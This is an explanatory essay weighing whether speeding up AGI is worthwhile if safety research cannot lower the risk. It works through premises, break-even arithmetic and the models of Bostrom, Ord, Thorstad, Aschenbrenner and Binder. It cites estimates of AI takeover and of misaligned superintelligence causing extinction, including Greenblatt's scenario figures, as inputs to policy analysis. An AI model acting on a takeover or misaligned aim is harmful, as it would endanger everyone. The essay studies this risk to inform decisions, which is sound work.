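# Whether speeding up AI is good or bad if safety work cannot reduce the risk

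## The question, the argument and the terms it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Superintelligence is AI that can do this work far better than people. Several companies are trying to build both, and people who expect them to succeed disagree about whether the world should speed up or slow down AI development.

The case for holding back mostly concerns alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or humanity intend. A superintelligence with other aims might kill everyone, and extra years of research might make this less likely. The case for hurrying mostly concerns what AGI could do if all went well, such as curing diseases, reversing ageing and making nearly everyone richer. One argument for hurrying is that, although the danger is real, perhaps nothing done beforehand can reduce it. In that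 case waiting would not make AGI any safer, and in the meantime people would die of illnesses that it might have cured.

Writers on the subject don't all have the same event in mind. Some write about transformative AI, a looser term for AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Most of the formal models treat the arrival of AGI or superintelligence as a single date, the launch, when someone puts it to full use. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) acknowledges that there may instead be a series of advances and deployments, but he expects the reasoning to still apply.

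### The argument in premises

Call the chance that launch kills everyone or permanently ruins the future the catastrophe probability. The argument then runs as follows.

1. Waiting does not lower the catastrophe probability.
2. Life after a successful launch would be much better than life now, or much longer, or both.
3. While the world waits, people die, and the survivors go without the better life.
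4. Therefore an earlier launch is better than a later one.

The usual case for delay, as described in *The standard case for delaying AI*, includes the claim that slower development gives researchers more time for safety work, and that this work lowers the risk that future AGIs have values at odds with human interests. Premise 1 contradicts this claim. Premise 2 is about the benefit of AGI, and premise 3 is about the harm of waiting for it. Bostrom, who compares the choice to a patient's decision about risky surgery, puts that harm at 170,000 deaths a day from disease, ageing and other causes.

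Matthew Barnett (2026) defends a version of the argument in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*. He thinks that the probability of AI directly causing human extinction is very low, and that delay "would not meaningfully lower this risk". The word "meaningfully" matters because Barnett does not treat every delay as a mistake. He would accept a one-year delay that cut the probability of extinction by ten percentage points, but would refuse a ten-year delay that cut it by one point.

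At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die in a year. Cutting the chance that all eight billion people die by one percentage point saves 80 million lives on average. A year's delay therefore saves more lives than it loses if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than about 0.8 points, counting only lives and assuming that AGI would have saved everyone who died in the meantime. Barnett's acceptable delay is above this threshold, at ten points a year, and his unacceptable one is below it, at a tenth of a point. (He puts the deaths in a lost decade at nearly a billion, while Bostrom's daily rate gives about 620 million, but either figure puts the threshold between Barnett's two cases.) The argument can therefore still hold if Premise 1 is slightly false, at least for someone who counts only the people alive today.

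### What "intractable" can mean

People who doubt that anyone can reduce the risk often say that AI safety is intractable. The EA Forum's *Tractability*, an entry on the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, defines tractability as the degree to which a given increase in resources would solve a problem. That is a definition about effort, and the argument for speed is about time. At least three different claims shelter under the one word:

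- The effort claim: one more researcher or one more dollar achieves nothing.
- The time claim: more years before launch achieve nothing.
- The choice claim: no change in governance, in who builds AGI or in how they launch it achieves anything.

The effort claim can be close to true while the time claim is false. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* measures tractability as the share of a problem that a doubling of resources would solve, and suggests that each further doubling solves a similar share. If so, one more person in a field of thousands makes almost no difference, but the whole field may still make a lot of progress in twenty years.

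A more drastic position also accepts the effort claim but rejects the time claim. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that worked on alignment for many years, wrote in its *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that the field was "very unlikely" to progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. A reader's comment beneath it quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, as saying he no longer believed that the present civilisation would solve alignment even with 30 to 50 years of hard work. Yet MIRI did not conclude that AGI might as well come soon. The same *Update* made an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI one of the institute's aims.

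The two positions are compatible because extra years can bring more than additional research of the same kind. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes alignment as solvable in principle but far beyond today's researchers. It proposes using biotechnology to enhance human intelligence, then giving the enhanced researchers years or decades to work on the problem. The page concedes that success is very uncertain, and the plan could not succeed at all in a race against AI companies. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's Scher, Abecassis and colleagues ask for a halt on similar grounds. They judge that developers are not on track to solve alignment before superintelligence arrives, and they would postpone superintelligence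 until the problem is solved, which could take decades.

Barnett holds nearly the opposite combination. He has no doubt that people can make technologies safer, and cites aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia. But he says they did this by using the technology at scale, watching what went wrong and fixing the next version. If AI follows the same course, effort achieves a lot but waiting achieves little. Premise 1 is about waiting, so it requires the time claim or something near it. Someone can therefore have good reason to want delay even if they think safety work is hopeless, or want to go faster even if they think it is highly effective.

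The choice claim matters because people can use a delay to change the conditions of launch. Suppose a launch in 2040 would be exactly as dangerous as one in 2030, given the same companies, laws and haste. Ten years might still be long enough to negotiate a treaty or put a more careful developer in charge. *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* distinguishes the alignment problem of building very powerful AI that is also safe from the "deployment problem" of reducing the risk that someone deploys a dangerous system anyway. Delay could help with deployment even if it did nothing for alignment.

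Estimates by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt suggest that such conditions could matter a great deal. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), he puts the chance of an AI takeover at 7% in his most favourable scenario and 75% in his least favourable. The scenarios differ mainly in political will and the effort that institutions put in. These are one person's judgements, and a takeover need not kill everyone. Still, anyone who finds even a fraction of that difference plausible has to reject the choice claim. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes four futures: a coordinated global halt, a national project that leads to American dominance, private development with little regulation, and a standoff in which states restrain one another by threatening to interfere. The choice claim implies that the probability of catastrophe is the same in all four.

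Even if the choice claim is false, delay is not necessarily better. If the most careful developer is ahead today, a long wait could waste its lead. A pause by one party may also hardly postpone launch. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. But the argument for speed is secure only if both the choice claim and the time claim hold. Otherwise, premise 1 is true only as long as nobody makes good use of the waiting time.

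### Risks that come once and risks that build up

Launching AGI and waiting to launch it expose people to different kinds of risk. A transition risk comes once, when the world enters a new condition. If launching AGI carries a 10% chance of catastrophe, and that chance stays fixed, the world faces the same 10% whether it launches this year or in thirty years. A background risk builds up with every year spent in the present condition. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the example that a large asteroid is more likely to strike by 2030 than by 2029. Bostrom calls transition risk "step risk" and background risk "state risk".

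Background risks are usually measured by their hazard rate, the chance per year that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. A person with a hazard rate of death of 2.5% a year has about a one in forty chance of dying within a year. If the rate never changed, the average time left would be one divided by the rate, or 40 years. Real death rates rise with age, but assuming a constant rate simplifies the calculations. If the hazard rate of extinction were 0.1% a year, the chance of extinction within a century would be a little under 10%.

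AGI involves both kinds of risk. Launching it is a transition risk, but a successful launch might reduce background risks such as cancer and engineered pandemics. Waiting always carries some danger because background risks continue in the meantime, even if the delay doesn't change the risk of the launch itself.

### A fixed low risk and a fixed high one

A fixed catastrophe probability is one that does not change with time. How large it is remains an open question that is not part of the four-line argument above.

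Suppose that people today have 40 years left on average and that a successful launch would give them 80. Let *A* stand for the 40 years, *B* for the 80, *p* for the catastrophe probability, and *S* for the chance that a person lives to see the launch. Someone who dies before the launch date gets only the years up to then. Someone who reaches it swaps the *A* years still ahead for a gamble worth (1 − *p*) × *B*. With a constant death rate, expected years of life come to

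*A* + *S* × [(1 − *p*) × *B* − *A*].

Delay changes only *S* here, and *S* shrinks as the launch date gets later. If *p* is 10%, the bracket equals 32. An immediate launch then gives 72 years, a launch in twenty years gives about 59, and no launch gives 40, so an earlier launch is better. If *p* is 60%, the bracket equals −8, and the same three options give 32, about 35 and 40 years, so a later launch is better and no launch is best.

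So if the risk is fixed, a moderate delay is never the best option in this simple model. It is best to launch either now or never, depending on the value of the bracketed expression. Never launching is also the best option in Bostrom's fuller model when the initial risk is extremely high and safety work makes no progress. The argument for speed therefore also needs the premise that the fixed risk is low enough to be worth taking. Barnett supplies this premise when he calls the risk very low.

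In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky calls "now or never" a false dichotomy. He considers the risk very high today but not fixed, and he wants humanity to build superintelligence eventually, after it has learned how. He thinks a rushed superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. Delay would then cause no additional deaths, since the people AGI was supposed to save would die too. To help those people, he recommends ordinary medical research, narrowly focused AI and brain preservation.

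A 10% risk is easily worth taking in the example, but Scher and colleagues call a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. They believe a halt would let people lower the risk, which is impossible by assumption in the example. They also compare the risk with the far smaller ones that regulators tolerate in the nuclear industry, whereas in the example it is compared only with the years that people stand to gain.

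### Whose welfare counts

The example also counted only people already alive. This reflects the person-affecting view, on which only the interests of existing people matter. On this view, a year's delay is bad because about 62 million of them die during it. On the impersonal view, everyone who might come to exist matters too, so extinction is bad both because eight billion people die and because future generations never exist.

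The choice between these views changes how strictly premise 1 has to hold. For existing people alone, the break-even point was a fall in the probability of catastrophe of around 0.8 percentage points a year. Someone who also counts a vast future population has far more to lose from a catastrophe, so even a tiny fall in its probability might be worth a long wait, though counting that population also makes each year of delay a large loss.

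### The quantities that recur

A handful of quantities turn up in nearly every model of the question. The symbols below are Bostrom's.

| Quantity | Symbol | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe probability if launch came today | p₀ | 20% |
| Its yearly fall, as a share of what remains | g | 10%, so that 20% becomes 18% after one year and about 12% after five |
| Death rate before launch | m₀ | 1 in 40 a year |
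| Death rate after a successful launch | m₁ | 1 in 1,400 a year, roughly that of a healthy 20-year-old |
| Quality of life before and after launch | q₀, q₁ | Life after launch is twice as good, so q₁ is twice q₀ |

The time claim is that g is zero. Barnett's examples are in percentage points, but g is a proportion of the risk, so a g of 10% lowers a 20% risk by two percentage points and a 1% risk by only a tenth of a point.

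A quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, is a year of life weighted by how good it is. How much a very long life is worth also depends on two assumptions, a discount rate and diminishing marginal utility. A discount rate gives less weight to later benefits. At 3% a year, a good year that begins a decade from now counts for about three quarters of one that begins today. Diminishing marginal utility means each further unit of income or life adds less value than the one before. Bostrom illustrates this with a coin flip that few people would accept, in which heads doubles the rest of your life and tails ends it at once.

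The length of the future has no single symbol because it depends on whose future is meant. For a person alive today, it follows from m₁, so a death rate of 1 in 1,400 a year means 1,400 more years on average. For humanity, it depends on the hazard rate of extinction after launch, which could be close to zero or higher than it is now.

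## 2003–2014: what delay costs and why Bostrom put safety first

On the impersonal view, the loss from a year's delay goes far beyond the 62 million people who die in the meantime, because it also includes the people who could have existed if civilisation had spread into space a year earlier. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many people that might be. He used the estimate to argue that safety matters more than speed, even though the number is so large that it looks like an overwhelming argument for speed.

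### The cost of a second's delay

Bostrom starts with the roughly 10¹³ (ten trillion) stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. He supposes that an advanced civilisation could use each star to power a planet-sized computer performing 10⁴² operations a second. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷ or fewer. If a computer can support a person by simulating a brain and its surroundings in enough detail, each star could support 10²⁵ people at once, and the whole supercluster could support 10³⁸. Each century of delay would then mean about 10³⁸ fewer lives, or about 10²⁹ fewer for every second of delay.

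Not everyone believes that a simulation could be a person, so he adds a second estimate with only biological humans. With ten billion people around each star, the total is 10²³, and the loss is still more than ten trillion lives for each second of delay. He also mentions a published figure of 10⁴⁶ lives a century but doesn't rely on it, because it would require people to use all the energy now going to waste, and no known technology comes close to making that possible.

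The conclusion depends as much on moral assumptions as on astronomy. Bostrom assumes that the lives would be worth living, that one person's happiness counts for no less because many others are happy, and that a life counts equally whenever it is lived. He thinks the conclusion would survive some discounting of the future, though the rate would have to be very low. At 3% a year, a benefit a thousand years away counts for less than a trillionth of the same benefit today, and most of the supercluster is millions of light years away.

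### Why safety comes first

The loss from each second of delay is enormous, but it is a tiny part of what could be lost. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people can realistically cause or prevent delays of only years or decades. A catastrophe could take away the entire future. Bostrom therefore compares delay with existential risk, the risk of an event that wipes out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtails its potential. He calculates that reducing this risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

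Bostrom doesn't spell out the arithmetic, but if the usable future lasts more than a billion years, 1% of it is more than 10 million years, and a one-year delay loses less than a billionth of the total. He concludes that for a utilitarian who wants as much welfare as possible, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* cites that phrase as the source of the view that people who care most about the long-term future should work only on existential risk. Barnett treats the essay as the foundation of the case against accelerating AI, though he rejects the argument. The EA Forum's entry *Astronomical waste* points out that authors who use the essay's title as a term usually mean the loss of the whole future through extinction, whereas Bostrom meant the loss caused by delay.

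Bostrom estimates how much delay a given reduction in risk would justify, but leaves open how much risk a particular delay would remove, so his argument doesn't show that going slower is safer. If premise 1 of the argument for speed is exactly true, delay does not reduce the risk, and the 10²⁹ potential lives lost with each second of delay again count in favour of speed.

### How far the risk has to fall

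How false would premise 1 have to be before a delay was worth it? Let *V* be the value of a future that starts now, *P* the chance that civilisation survives the launch, and *L* the share of *V* that a year's delay destroys. Launching now is worth *P* × *V*. If a year's wait raises the chance of survival by *D*, waiting is worth

(*P* + *D*) × (1 − *L*) × *V*.

Waiting is better when the fall in risk, *D*, is greater than about *L* × *P*. Since *P* cannot be more than one, a *D* greater than *L* is always enough.

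In forum debates, people often put *L* at one part in ten billion. Pablo and Leo, who edited the EA Forum entry, credit the estimate to a 2013 blog post by Paul Christiano. It rests on a rough argument that the universe has existed for about ten billion years, so it would be surprising if natural processes destroyed much more than a ten-billionth of its value each year. Pablo and Leo add that the observed rates of cosmic expansion and of stars burning down seem consistent with this.

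The philosopher Toby Ord calculated a better figure from standard cosmology in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021). The expansion of space is accelerating, so galaxies are continually passing out of reach of anything sent from Earth, even light. The region still within reach has a radius of 16.5 billion light years and contains about 20 billion galaxies. Its radius shrinks by about one light year a year, measured on a grid that stretches with space. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so it shrinks by about three parts in 16.5 billion a year, close to Ord's figure of one part in five billion. That makes the threshold about twice as high as the forum's figure.

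This is a loss of three galaxies a year in absolute terms, but Ord (2020) had already argued in *The precipice* that the relative loss is what matters. He estimates that it would take 50 million years to lose 1% of the reachable universe, which fits Bostrom's "over 10 million". Ord also says that a year's delay is worthwhile if it improves, by one part in five billion, the chance of surviving to set out, the speed of the spacecraft, or what civilisation does with each galaxy it reaches.

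These figures assume that nobody else is settling the universe. Bostrom considered only one supercluster partly because, in a larger region, other civilisations are more likely to get there first. If one started a billion light years away and both spread at nearly the speed of light, they would meet in the middle, and a year's delay on our side would move the meeting point half a light year towards us. Ignoring the expansion of space, we would lose about one part in 300 million of the volume we could settle. The threshold is then more than ten times higher, but still tiny.

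Someone nearly convinced that waiting is useless might give only a 1% chance that a year's delay would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points, and otherwise expect it to change nothing. The expected fall in risk is then 0.01 × 0.001, or 0.00001, which is 100,000 times the forum's threshold and 50,000 times Ord's. To prefer speed on these grounds, they would have to put the chance that the delay helps below one in five million. It is hard to imagine evidence about AI research that could justify so much confidence.

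For someone who takes the impersonal view, doubt about safety work is therefore not enough to justify speeding up AI. But the calculation changes if waiting might also raise the risk, for example by letting a less careful developer catch up. A 1% chance that a year's delay adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk cancels out the 1% chance that it removes the same amount. In practice, the lost galaxies then don't matter, and the choice depends on whether a delay is more likely to raise or lower the risk.

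Background risk matters for the same reason. Suppose there is a one in 100,000 chance each year that something other than AGI ends civilisation, and that a successful launch would remove this danger. Waiting a year then lowers the chance of survival by 0.00001, which cancels the entire expected gain in the example. The threshold of one in five billion applies only if the year of waiting is otherwise almost perfectly safe.

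### People alive today

As Bostrom said in 2003, someone who cares only about existing people has much less reason to put safety first. He defined the person-affecting view slightly more broadly, to include people who will come to exist. But he noted that almost anything we do changes which people are born, so hardly any particular future person ends up better or worse off because of it. In practice, the view is therefore about the present population.

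If none of the six billion people alive at the time would live to benefit from the settlement of space, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of them. Bostrom put that loss in the same range as world poverty, hunger and disease. Preventing extinction would then be very important, but it wouldn't automatically come before everything else.

He thought, however, that nobody should put the chance of living that long below about 1%, because people have predicted technology so badly in the past. Medicine might eventually stop ageing, and people who survived until then might live for billions of subjective years. How much that is worth depends on diminishing marginal utility. Bill Gates doesn't seem to be vastly happier than people with far less money, but extra years of healthy life and greater mental powers might not lose their value in the same way. If they don't, even a small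 chance of such a life is worth a great deal.

Existing people have a strong reason to avoid catastrophe and a strong reason to hurry, since they benefit only if they are still alive when the technology arrives. In Bostrom's view, a utilitarian who counts everyone should always choose safety over speed when they conflict, while one who counts only existing people has to weigh death from old age against death in a catastrophe. He did not try to calculate that balance in 2003 and only later built models to do so.

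On the simple break-even figures, a year's delay has to lower the risk by about 0.8 percentage points to be justified for existing people. That is nearly 40 million times Ord's threshold, which also counts future generations. If a year's delay lowered the risk by 0.1 points and changed nothing else, it would be worthwhile only if future generations count.

### What *Superintelligence* added

Bostrom returned to timing in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), this time focusing on AI. According to an online reading group host's summary in *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom judged the background risk of remaining in a world without superintelligence to be low compared with the transition risk of creating it. If so, waiting carries little danger, and anything that makes the transition safer is worth having.

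Bostrom applied this to computer hardware. Faster chips would bring machine intelligence sooner, and developers could build it by brute force with less understanding of how it worked. Once it existed, plentiful hardware could let it improve very quickly, leaving people less time to respond. Cheap computing would also help small projects compete, and he expected them to be less careful. He saw some advantages, but concluded that faster hardware progress was probably bad on the impersonal view. He thought speed was generally good on the person-affecting view, because advanced technology might save people who would otherwise die within the century.

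The host of the group agreed, with a reservation. If people alive today have a modest chance of living much longer, they have much more to lose in a catastrophe, so even someone who considers only their interests should be careful about trading safety for speed. The reservation doesn't settle the matter, because those people also lose more by dying before the technology arrives.

Kenzi Amodei, whose objections *Superintelligence 27* also describes, questioned whether the background risk was low. Astronomers can detect about 10²² stars, but nobody has seen a sign of another civilisation. Her argument is that something, known as the "Great Filter", must stop nearly all of those stars from producing a civilisation that spreads visibly through space. If the filter still lies ahead of humanity, something is likely to destroy us before we spread. It probably isn't a superintelligence that takes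 over and expands, because we would be able to see the ones that other civilisations had built. If civilisations are also fairly safe once they have a well-designed superintelligence, the danger must come earlier, which would make the years before AGI much more dangerous than Bostrom assumed.

The argument is clever, but it is a weak reason to speed up AI. The obstacle may well be behind us, since nobody knows how hard it is for life to begin. A commenter in the reading group also pointed out that an AI could destroy a civilisation without spreading across the universe. And if some unknown danger stops almost every civilisation at our stage, building AGI a few years earlier seems unlikely to save ours.

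### Thorstad's objection

The impersonal argument depends on humanity having a very long future. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that this is hard to assume for people who think existential risk is high. If the risk stays high, humanity won't last long enough to settle the galaxies.

His simplest model gives every century the same value and the same risk of extinction, *r*. The future is then worth (1 − *r*)/*r* centuries like the present one. That is nearly a thousand centuries if the risk is 0.1% a century, but only four if it is 20%, which is close to what several prominent researchers have estimated for this century. In this model, removing all the risk from this century alone is worth at most one extra century of human life, which is a lot but far less than 10³⁸ lives.

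Cutting risk is worth only a little more if the future keeps getting better. Thorstad considers a case in which the value of each century grows with the square of time. If the risk is 20% per century, cutting this century's risk to 18% is still worth less than five centuries like this one. If value grew with the cube of time, as it might for settlements spreading outwards at a steady speed, the cut would be worth about 60 by the same method. Cutting the risk in every century by a tenth, with no growth in value, is worth five ninths of a century.

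Thorstad mainly compares existential risk with other good causes, such as poverty, but his model also affects the case for delay. A risk of 20% a century is about 0.22% a year. If people face that risk while they wait, regardless of what they do about AGI, the threshold rises from one in five billion to roughly 0.2 percentage points a year, assuming that life after AGI would be much better than life now. The sceptic in the earlier example, with an expected fall of 0.001 points, should then prefer speed. High risk after launch doesn't have this effect by itself, because a future that will last four centuries on average is just as long if it begins a year later.

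The usual reply is that the present is exceptionally dangerous and that the risk will fall if humanity gets through it. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis and accepts that it could restore the enormous value of safety, but only in a strong form. The table gives his estimates of the value of cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18%, measured in centuries like the present one.

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 50 centuries |
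|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

So the danger must pass quickly, and the risk must then be very low. Thorstad doubts this will happen, because the people most worried about the risk attribute it to new technology, and future technology will be even more powerful. He is not persuaded that humanity will become wiser. For instance, if the world acted as one country, it would consider everyone's safety instead of one nation's, but the largest nations already contain more than 15% of the world's people. He thinks unity could make existential risk at most about twenty times more important to governments, far less than the hypothesis requires.

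There are still reasons to expect lower risk. Ord argues that a civilisation spread over many planets and galaxies would be much harder to destroy, just as a species outlives its individual members. This is convincing for asteroids and most wars, but less so for a hostile AI that could follow people to their settlements. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue that richer societies are willing to give up more for safety.

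Uncertainty also favours the impersonal argument. If there is a 1% chance that the risk falls at once to 0.01% a century, and it otherwise stays at 20%, the expected value of the future rises from four centuries to about 104. Nearly all of that value comes from the unlikely case. A standard worry about multiplying probabilities by values in this way, which philosophers call fanaticism, is that it lets tiny chances of huge gains decide everything. Bostrom's argument faces the same worry whenever the chance that waiting helps is very small.

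Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that AI itself will end the dangerous period, perhaps by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage the risks. This possibility matters most for a decision about AGI. If a successful launch would make the world safe for millions of years, even a slightly safer launch is worth an enormous amount. But there is also a reason to hurry, because each year before launch carries dangers that AGI would have removed. Someone who attributes nearly all of the 20% to AI has few other dangers to escape and can wait for small improvements in safety. Someone who expects most of it to come from war and engineered pandemics should accept a year's delay only if it lowers the risk of the launch by close to 0.2 percentage points.

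## 2020–2021: models of growth, background risk and the best time to deploy

Thorstad doubts that the dangerous period will end, but it might, because people may be willing to pay more for safety as they grow richer. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then at Columbia University, built an economic model of this in *Existential Risk and Growth*, which he drafted in 2019 and released as a working paper in 2020. He and the Oxford economist Philip Trammell rebuilt the model in 2024. Both versions are about technology in general, but in 2021 Binder applied similar reasoning to the launch of AGI, using a model simple enough to solve in a few lines.

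### Why richer people buy more safety

An extra thousand dollars matters less to a rich person than to a poor one, but an extra year of life doesn't lose its value in the same way. As people grow richer, they should therefore give up more consumption to stay alive. How much more depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 2, a year of life is worth four times annual consumption to someone who consumes five times as much as the level at which life is barely worth living, and nine times to someone who consumes ten times that level. If γ is 0.5, a year of life is worth less than twice annual consumption, however rich the person is.

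In Aschenbrenner's model, people divide their work between consumption and safety. The yearly chance of an existential catastrophe is proportional to

*C*^ε ÷ *H*^β,

where *C* is total consumption and *H* is total safety output, which covers anything from secure laboratories to arms treaties. The exponent ε (epsilon) measures how strongly consumption raises the risk, and β (beta) how strongly safety lowers it. His simulation starts from a hazard rate of 0.1% a year today, with about 95% of workers producing consumption. The hazard keeps rising for a while. Then people move workers and later scientists into safety, and it falls towards zero. Economists call a rise and fall of this kind a Kuznets curve, and pollution sometimes follows one as countries grow richer.

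None of this requires people to care much about the distant future. Aschenbrenner assumes an impatient public that discounts the future at 2% a year. If γ is 2, doubling the public's consumption raises its concern for safety about as much as cutting that discount rate to 1%.

According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the data seem consistent with a growing preference for safety over growth. Aschenbrenner's prediction that existential risk will eventually fall is much harder to check. In his model, risk rises for hundreds of years before it falls, so the rising risk of the past century fits both his model and one in which risk rises forever.

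### How speed can lower the total risk

The long-run chance of survival depends on the sum of all the yearly risks, so a higher peak in risk can be worth it if the danger ends sooner. In Aschenbrenner's model, population growth drives research, and he doubled the population growth rate from 1% to 2% a year for 30 years. The yearly risk rose at first, and an observer centuries later would still have concluded that growth had made the world more dangerous. But people also became rich enough to turn to safety earlier, and the long-run chance of survival rose from 19.3% to 20.8%.

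Faster growth improves survival only if the extra wealth lasts. When he simulated 40 years of fast population growth followed by 40 years of none, the chance of survival fell by about 0.17 percentage points, because people lived through extra danger and ended up no richer.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a reason why speeding up could reduce risk that doesn't depend on wealth. If the hazard depends only on how advanced technology is, and civilisation has to pass through every level to reach a safe one, then moving faster means spending fewer years at each level. Ten years at a hazard of 0.1% a year add up to a risk of about 1%, and passing through the same levels in five years halves it. In their simulation, the hazard is 0.1% a year today and peaks in about 25 years, and civilisation has a 65% chance of surviving from now on. Jumping ten years ahead would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage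 points.

Both simulations start from the same hazard today, but one gives a 19% chance of survival and the other 65%. The difference comes from assumptions about the coming centuries, which nobody can check, so the direction of the effect deserves more attention than its size.

Stopping for good would eventually be fatal in either version. At a constant hazard of 0.1% a year, the chance of extinction reaches one half in about 700 years and keeps rising. Aschenbrenner concludes in *The Risks of Stagnation* that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety". A short pause carries much less risk. If the chance of long-run survival is 65%, one extra year at today's hazard lowers that chance by about 0.065 percentage points, so a year's delay would still be worthwhile if it made the launch of AGI safer by 0.1 percentage points.

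### When the result fails

The effect of growth depends on γ and on how ε compares with β. The table simplifies Aschenbrenner's own summary of the cases.

| | ε is below β | ε is moderately above β | ε is far above β |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed share of work goes to safety | Risk falls towards zero | Risk keeps rising, so catastrophe is certain | Catastrophe is certain |
| People choose the share, γ is 1 or less | Risk falls towards zero | Risk never falls to zero, so catastrophe is certain | Catastrophe is certain |
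| People choose the share, γ is above 1 | Risk falls towards zero | Risk rises and then falls towards zero | Catastrophe is certain |

Aschenbrenner thinks the bottom middle cell is most likely. Studies of investment and labour supply mostly find that γ is above 1. Risk also seems to have grown over the past century even though people now put more effort into safety, which suggests that ε is greater than β. But he calls the right-hand column, where catastrophe is certain, "surprisingly possible". Where that column begins depends on how quickly research runs into diminishing returns. Under the most pessimistic estimate he uses, it begins once ε is more than one and a half times β, and under the most optimistic, once ε is more than three times β. He leaves this column aside because nothing anyone did in that case could secure a long future.

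The hopeful cases all assume that spending can reduce the risk. In the 2024 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner require that a society could always lower its hazard by holding consumption constant and spending all the extra output from new technology on safety. If no amount of spending reduces the risk, being richer doesn't help, and faster growth improves the odds of survival only if technology becomes safe by itself at some higher level. If it never does, catastrophe comes whatever the rate of growth, and faster growth may bring it sooner.

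This makes the growth argument hard to combine with the argument for speed based on intractable risk. Someone who wants AGI soon because they think nothing can make it safer can't also expect a richer world to reduce that risk by spending more on safety. They could still hope that growth would reduce the risk from pandemics or nuclear war.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also assume that everything speeds up together, and they give an example of what can happen if it doesn't. In the example, the hazard is the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor that shrinks as 1/(1 + *t*)², where *t* is the number of years from now. The safety factor shrinks at this rate however fast technology advances. If technology grows as (1 + *t*)^0.5, the total risk is finite and civilisation may survive, but if it grows as (1 + *t*)^1.5, the total is infinite and catastrophe is certain. This case is a concern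 if alignment research needs time that money can't replace.

*AI acceleration*, an article in the newsletter Faster, please!, nevertheless treats the 2024 paper as support for speeding up AI, and ends by warning that slowing it may be the biggest risk. The paper doesn't establish that, because its main result is about progress across the board. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that it may be safer to speed up some technologies, such as vaccines, and hold back others, such as tools for engineering pathogens. They also say that their argument is no objection to regulating dangerous technologies, since strict regulation is one of the main ways wealth makes the world safer in their model.

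The argument about crossing dangerous levels quickly doesn't apply to the transition risk of launching AGI. If each new technology carries a fixed chance of disaster when people first try it, as in the economist Charles Jones's models, going faster brings the danger sooner but doesn't change its size. Only stopping before the dangerous step avoids it. If trying several technologies at once adds to the danger, going faster makes things worse unless people respond with more safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that a good safety response makes it more likely that speed lowers total risk, but they assume that one safety measure can cover many experiments. Testing waste water for new pathogens works this way, but laboratory safety equipment doesn't, because every laboratory needs its own.

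Carl Shulman, quoted by a commenter under *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, makes a more basic objection. The model treats policy on existential risk as one collective choice between consumption and danger, but nobody makes that choice for the whole world. He thinks competition holds safety back more than a lack of wealth does. Aschenbrenner had conceded part of this in his draft. Preventing extinction benefits every country, so each has a reason to leave the work to others, and he didn't offer the curve as a forecast of what real governments would do. Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse the result. A race between AI companies looks like a plausible example, since a company that fears being overtaken may cut its testing short even if its customers are rich.

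According to Harris (2023) in *Summary*, Thorstad also objects that the worst risks come from growth in technology rather than growth in consumption. Consuming less might reduce carbon emissions, but that alone wouldn't stop someone from engineering a plague. In 2024 Trammell and Aschenbrenner made the hazard depend directly on technology, which they believe answers the objection. This change addresses the source of the danger, but the model still assumes that people can reduce the danger by giving up consumption.

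In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner look for the rate of technological growth that minimizes total risk. They find that it is typically above zero and may well be high. Up to that rate, faster growth allows both more consumption and less risk, but beyond it people have to accept more risk to consume more.

### When to launch

Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) compares two dangers. Until someone launches a superintelligent system, the world faces a yearly hazard *h* of extinction from other causes, such as nuclear war or engineered pandemics. At launch, there is a chance *r* that the system is misaligned and everyone dies. If it is aligned, humanity achieves its full potential. Waiting lowers *r* but exposes the world to *h* for longer. The model leaves out wealth, and the only aim is to maximize the chance that humanity achieves its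 full potential.

Suppose *r* starts at *r*₀ and falls at a steady rate *g*, so that after *t* years it is *r*₀e^(−*gt*). The chance of getting through those years is e^(−*ht*), and the overall chance of success is

*W* = e^(−*ht*) × (1 − *r*).

Waiting a little longer changes *W* at the rate

e^(−*ht*) × [*g* × *r* − *h* × (1 − *r*)].

Inside the brackets, *g* × *r* is the yearly fall in the launch risk, and *h* × (1 − *r*) is the yearly loss from other dangers. The loss includes the factor 1 − *r* because dying early only costs humanity a success that it had a 1 − *r* chance of getting. While the gain is larger than the loss, it is better to wait. The two are equal when

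*r* = *h*/(*g* + *h*),

and that is the moment to launch.

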